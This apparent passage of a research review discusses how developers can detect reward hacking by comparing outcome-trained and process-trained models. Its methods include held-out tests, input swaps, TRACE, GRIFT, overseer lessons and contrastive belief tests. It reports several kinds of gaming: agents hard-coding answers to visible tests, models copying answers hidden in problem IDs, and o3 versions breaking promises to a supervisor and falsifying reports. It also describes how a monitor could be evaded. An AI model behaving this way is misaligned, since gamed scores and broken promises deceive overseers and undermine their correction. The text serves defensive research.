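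Zhao and colleagues count every such drop as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests, but an agent whose features fail to work together may just not have been able to do the job. This affects what a developer sees when rescoring a pair of models on held-out tests. If both scored 98% on the visible tests, and the process-trained one is less able and drops further, a new gap appears. That gap could reflect a difference in general skill rather than a secret method.

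Held-out tests have flaws too. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, warns that a program may fail them because the tests are incomplete. Held-out tests also miss some exploits. When Huang, Xu and colleagues reran 505 confirmed exploits on held-out data in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 38 (7.5%) still passed.

### Changing what the models see

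Rescoring on held-out tests won't reveal a shortcut that also works on those tests. This was the problem in the loan task, where the researchers had to swap applicants' nationalities to find out what the model was using.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a similar swap in mathematics. They put the correct answer in each question, disguised as a problem ID, and trained models that learned to copy it while writing plausible reasoning. They then replaced the ID with a wrong answer. If a model was right with the correct ID and wrong with the false one, it had been copying.

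*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage such a loophole does. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the disguised answers got 67.9% of test questions right when it could see those answers. It scored only 5.7% on a stricter measure, which required it to stay right when the hint was wrong. A model trained on clean questions scored 48.4%. On these figures, the loophole made the first model look almost 20 points better than the second when it was really more than 40 points worse.

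A swap works only if the developer suspects the right input. One way to find inputs to test is to measure how much reasoning a model needs, because copying an answer usually takes less reasoning than solving the problem. TRACE, a method from Wang, Joshi and colleagues, cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer each time, and records the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that copies the answer might be right 90% of the time at every cut-off, for a score of 0.9. If a model's success rate rises steadily from 0 to 90% as it works through the problem, its score is 0.45. The researchers raise an alarm when the score exceeds the same model's average score before reinforcement learning.

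They report F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are right. For a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE scored almost 100% in mathematics and 60% in programming. A much larger AI model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating scored about 70% in mathematics and less than 10% in programming. TRACE could also point to a loophole nobody had suspected. When the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, it identified the problem IDs as the difference.

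TRACE can flag skill as cheating. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down will also answer correctly when its reasoning is cut short, and some recent models can solve hard problems this way. TRACE could therefore flag an outcome-trained model with real hidden knowledge as well as one that copies answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where a model has to reason at length. They suggest using scores on clean questions to correct for models that keep writing after they could already answer correctly.

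Wang, Pham and colleagues look inside the model instead. For each response, their method, GRIFT, calculates how the model's weights would have to change to make that response more likely. It compresses this change into a short list of numbers, the gradient fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two groups. An expert then inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which group contains the hacking, though in the experiments a strong language model did this.

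On multiple-choice logic questions, GRIFT's F1 was about 80%, compared with 60% for TRACE and 40% for an AI model reading the reasoning. In programming, the scores were about 80%, 60% and 10%. The comparison favored GRIFT, because the other methods did not get to inspect any examples. GRIFT also needs access to the model's weights. It became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because its sorting method tends to produce groups of similar size. It is therefore most useful early in training, before the model uses the loophole in almost every response.

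A detector may also miss hacks that fail. *hacktrace* (2026) compares monitors trained to recognize successful exploits with monitors trained to recognize the behaviour itself, on programming problems where the model could edit the tests. The score is the chance that a monitor ranks a hack above an honest response, so random guessing would score 0.5. Monitors trained on successful exploits scored 0.882 to 0.987 at finding those, but only 0.133 to 0.650 at finding attempts. Training on behaviour raised the score for attempts to at least 0.962. The performance gap also misses failed attempts to cheat, since they don't improve the model's measured performance.

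### Explaining the method to the overseers

If the outcome-trained model's lead survives the held-out tests and the input swaps, the overseers may be missing something. To find out what, the developer can collect steps that the outcome-trained model takes and the overseers reject, work out why those steps help, and teach the overseers what it learns. Schut and colleagues similarly taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters, but without a control group.

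A developer should include one, because overseers might change their ratings simply because they have learned that the model is usually right. The chip company could give one group of designers the real lesson, another a lesson of the same length on an unrelated subject, and another a convincing but false explanation of the same placements. Each group rates new placements before and after its lesson, and the slower simulator determines which placements are useful. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

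| Lesson | Useful placements approved | Useless placements approved |
|---|---|---|
| Real explanation | 30% → 60% | 20% → 22% |
| Unrelated subject | 30% → 32% | 20% → 21% |
| False explanation | 30% → 45% | 20% → 40% |

Designers who heard the real explanation became much better at telling useful placements from useless ones. Those who heard the false explanation judged placements more generously but no more accurately. If the real explanation had had the same effect as the false one, the company would have persuaded its overseers without teaching them anything.

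Letting the outcome-trained model write the lesson is risky. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting a model explain an action before the overseer decides whether to approve it makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The model can make its explanation look better than it is. It would be safer for engineers to write the lesson and check each claim in it. For example, if the lesson is that a gap between two components reduces heat, they can remove the gap and measure the temperature.

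The ratings also save money by showing when not to retrain. If the lesson doesn't change which steps the overseers approve, a model retrained on their approval will be much the same as before.

### Retraining with better-informed overseers

Suppose the lesson works. The company now trains two new process-supervised models, one with designers who heard the real explanation and one with designers who heard the unrelated lesson. It scores everything on the slower simulator:

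| Model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained | 76 | – |
| Process-trained, original overseers | 71 | 5 |
| Process-trained, unrelated lesson | 72 | 4 |
| Process-trained, real explanation | 75 | 1 |

Without the control, the company would credit the lesson with closing 4 points of the gap. The comparison with the unrelated lesson shows that it closed only 3, and that practice or chance closed the other. These 3 points are the best estimate of how much the overseers' ignorance was lowering the process-trained model's performance. With differences this small, the company would need to repeat each training run several times.

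The gap might also stay open. To find out why, the company can ask the designers to predict what the outcome-trained model will do in new situations. If they can't, they haven't learned its method, and a better lesson may help. If they predict its actions correctly but still refuse to approve them, they probably have a reason, as loan officers would if the method relied on nationality. If they predict the actions and approve them, the gap more likely comes from the training setup than from the designers' judgment.

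### Testing what a model is trying to do

All these tests concern what the models can do and what the overseers know. To learn about a model's motives, a developer needs to test it in situations where what people want conflicts with what the model predicts will earn a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by writing thousands of fake news articles, internal memos, academic papers and other documents. In one set, the grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) gave higher scores to one coding style, while users preferred another. A second set reversed the two styles. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used the first style 90% of the time and the second copy used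 it 20% of the time, the 70-point difference would show how strongly the model favoured the grader over the users.

The documents had to describe both parties. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it.

To test the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training had made both models more sensitive to the grader's preferences, raising the average difference from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

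The most striking result concerns honesty. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that did not include safety training. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then face a programming task that it couldn't finish without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
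|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

According to the documents in both cases, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version mostly did what it believed the grader would reward. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify a report.

The two late copies had almost the same abilities, so this test detects something that the performance gap can't. It would make sense to run it on the process-trained model too, with documents in which the overseers approve of something users don't want, since a model can seek approval as well as reward.

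The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable, so a developer who finds no effect in a new model can't be sure the documents worked. Training on the documents may also change the model in other ways. *Propensities Please* (2026), which uses similar training to expose models that fake good behaviour, reports that in one setting this training raised reward hacking under active monitoring from 3% to 32%.

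### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose a developer decides that a gap above a certain size counts as an alarm for reward hacking. The chance that an alarm is right depends on how common hacking is, how often hacking triggers the alarm (the hit rate), and how often the alarm goes off without any hacking (the false-alarm rate):

chance that an alarm is right = (base rate × hit rate) / [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

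Huang and colleagues provide two possible base rates. They gave 17 language models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models hacked in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended tasks, such as evaluating a model and reporting the result, and in 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones, such as speeding up code.

Nobody has measured the hit rate or false-alarm rate of the performance gap. Assume, purely for illustration, that they are 80% and 10%. In 1,000 comparisons of each kind, the developer would see:

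| | Open-ended tasks | Narrow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of hacking | 305 | 29 |
| Correct alarms | 244 | 23 |
| False alarms | 70 | 97 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 78% | 19% |

A gap large enough to raise an alarm usually reflects hacking on open-ended tasks but is usually a false alarm on narrow ones. A developer who uses one threshold for both will either miss hacking on the open-ended tasks or waste a lot of time investigating the narrow ones.

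A 10% false-alarm rate is also optimistic. Outcome-supervised models often perform better for harmless reasons, so a developer who treats every positive gap as an alarm might get a false-alarm rate of 50%. The chance that an alarm is correct would then fall to 41% on open-ended tasks and 5% on narrow ones.

A gap alarm is much more reliable when held-out tests confirm it. As an illustration, we assume that these tests catch 90% of hacks, a little below the rate at which Huang and colleagues' reruns caught confirmed exploits, and wrongly flag 5% of honest work. If their mistakes are independent of the gap's, a confirmed alarm on a narrow task is right 81% of the time, up from 19% for the gap alone. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because the mistakes will probably overlap, as some exploits escape both checks.

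The base rates are rough too, because they describe AI agents that exploited weak scoring while they worked, not pairs of models trained in different ways. They also cover only reward hacking. No comparable figure exists for how often an outcome-trained model has knowledge that its overseers lack.

Developers can set the false-alarm rate of some other detectors in advance. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, sets each AI judge's threshold so that the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest responses in a sample. To do the same for the performance gap, a developer would need many pairs of models whose gaps have known causes.

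### The cost of a second model

If both runs start from the same saved model, the developer doesn't have to repeat the initial training on text. But the second run could roughly double the cost of reinforcement learning, and process supervision also takes overseers' time. If each label took one minute, the 800,000 step labels collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step* would take more than 13,000 hours.

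Using small models would be cheaper. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained matched pairs of small models, one with a loophole and one without, but they did not test whether small pairs predict what happens in large ones. In *SpecBench*, the drop on held-out tests was smaller for stronger models but larger for longer programs. The 90th percentile of the drop, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length, although individual programs varied widely around this trend. A small pair tested on short programs could therefore show a larger or smaller gap than a large pair would show on long ones.

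Pairs of small models are probably better for finding flaws in the scoring than for finding what the overseers don't know. If a small model learns to copy an answer from a problem ID, the scoring has a flaw that a larger model could exploit too. But a small model may never find the clever chip layout that a larger one would, so a small performance gap between the small models would not show that the overseers of a large model know enough.

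It is unclear whether any AI lab compares outcome-trained and process-trained versions of its main models as a warning system, and labs may do so without publishing the results. Labs have run related comparisons for research. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained matched pairs of a small Gemini model, and OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on the o3 study.

### Why a trend may be more useful than a threshold

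Tracking the gap between one pair of models through training cancels out constant differences between the two runs, which comparing the gap to a threshold can't do. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. If the fake documents about the grader are more convincing than those about users, every version of the model will appear to favour the grader. But all versions read the same documents, so this bias can't easily explain a rise in that apparent preference from one version to the next. The researchers suggest that a sudden rise during training might be a sign that the grader is rewarding something developers didn't intend, though they haven't tested this.

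Developers have to start measuring early to see a trend in the gap. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that a model could learn to copy a plainly stated answer within a few training steps, but took longer when it had to calculate the answer from a hint such as 3 × 3 + 3. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' mathematics experiment, hacking was dominant by about step 20. A developer who saved the model every 100 steps would have seen only a large, steady gap.

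More training doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In *SpecBench*, giving coding agents more attempts to improve a program did not eliminate their drops on the held-out tests, and the worst drops often grew.

### What a large gap would justify

An alarm can be wrong most of the time and still be worth investigating. Suppose an investigation costs $50,000 and an undetected hack would cost $1 million. With a 19% chance of hacking, the expected loss is $190,000, so the investigation is worthwhile if it is likely to find the problem. With a 5% chance, the expected loss is $50,000, the same as the cost of investigating. Neither probability would justify scrapping the model or announcing that it is deceptive.

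During the investigation, the developer should avoid relying on the outcome-trained model for decisions that are hard to check or reverse. The process-trained model may be a reasonable substitute if it has passed the same held-out tests.

If the gap comes from exploited scoring errors, the developer should correct the scoring and train again from a version saved before the hacking began. Telling a model not to cheat does little. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning against shortcuts lowered the rate of hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, leaving it above 50%. Removing suspicious examples from the training data works better, but only partly. Wang, Pham and colleagues started with a model that had begun to hack, which answered 30.5% of mathematics questions correctly by the strict standard. Further training on responses filtered by GRIFT raised this to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% for randomly chosen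 responses. A model that had never seen the loophole scored 48.4%.

Adding the alarm to the reward would be a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. For example, a model penalized for a high TRACE score might learn to delay its copied answer until the end of its reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also expect this but haven't tested it.

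For current systems, Farquhar and colleagues recommend that developers try more monitoring before MONA, except when they can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. For example, a bank that must not discriminate might use MONA and accept less accurate loan decisions.

The hardest case is a lead that survives every test and that overseers still can't explain. The model may still be safe to use if the developer can check each result, as with a chip layout that engineers can simulate and then measure. When results take years to appear, as with a long-range forecast or an economic policy, the developer can't rely on such checks and should keep the model in an advisory role, where people act only on recommendations they can justify independently.
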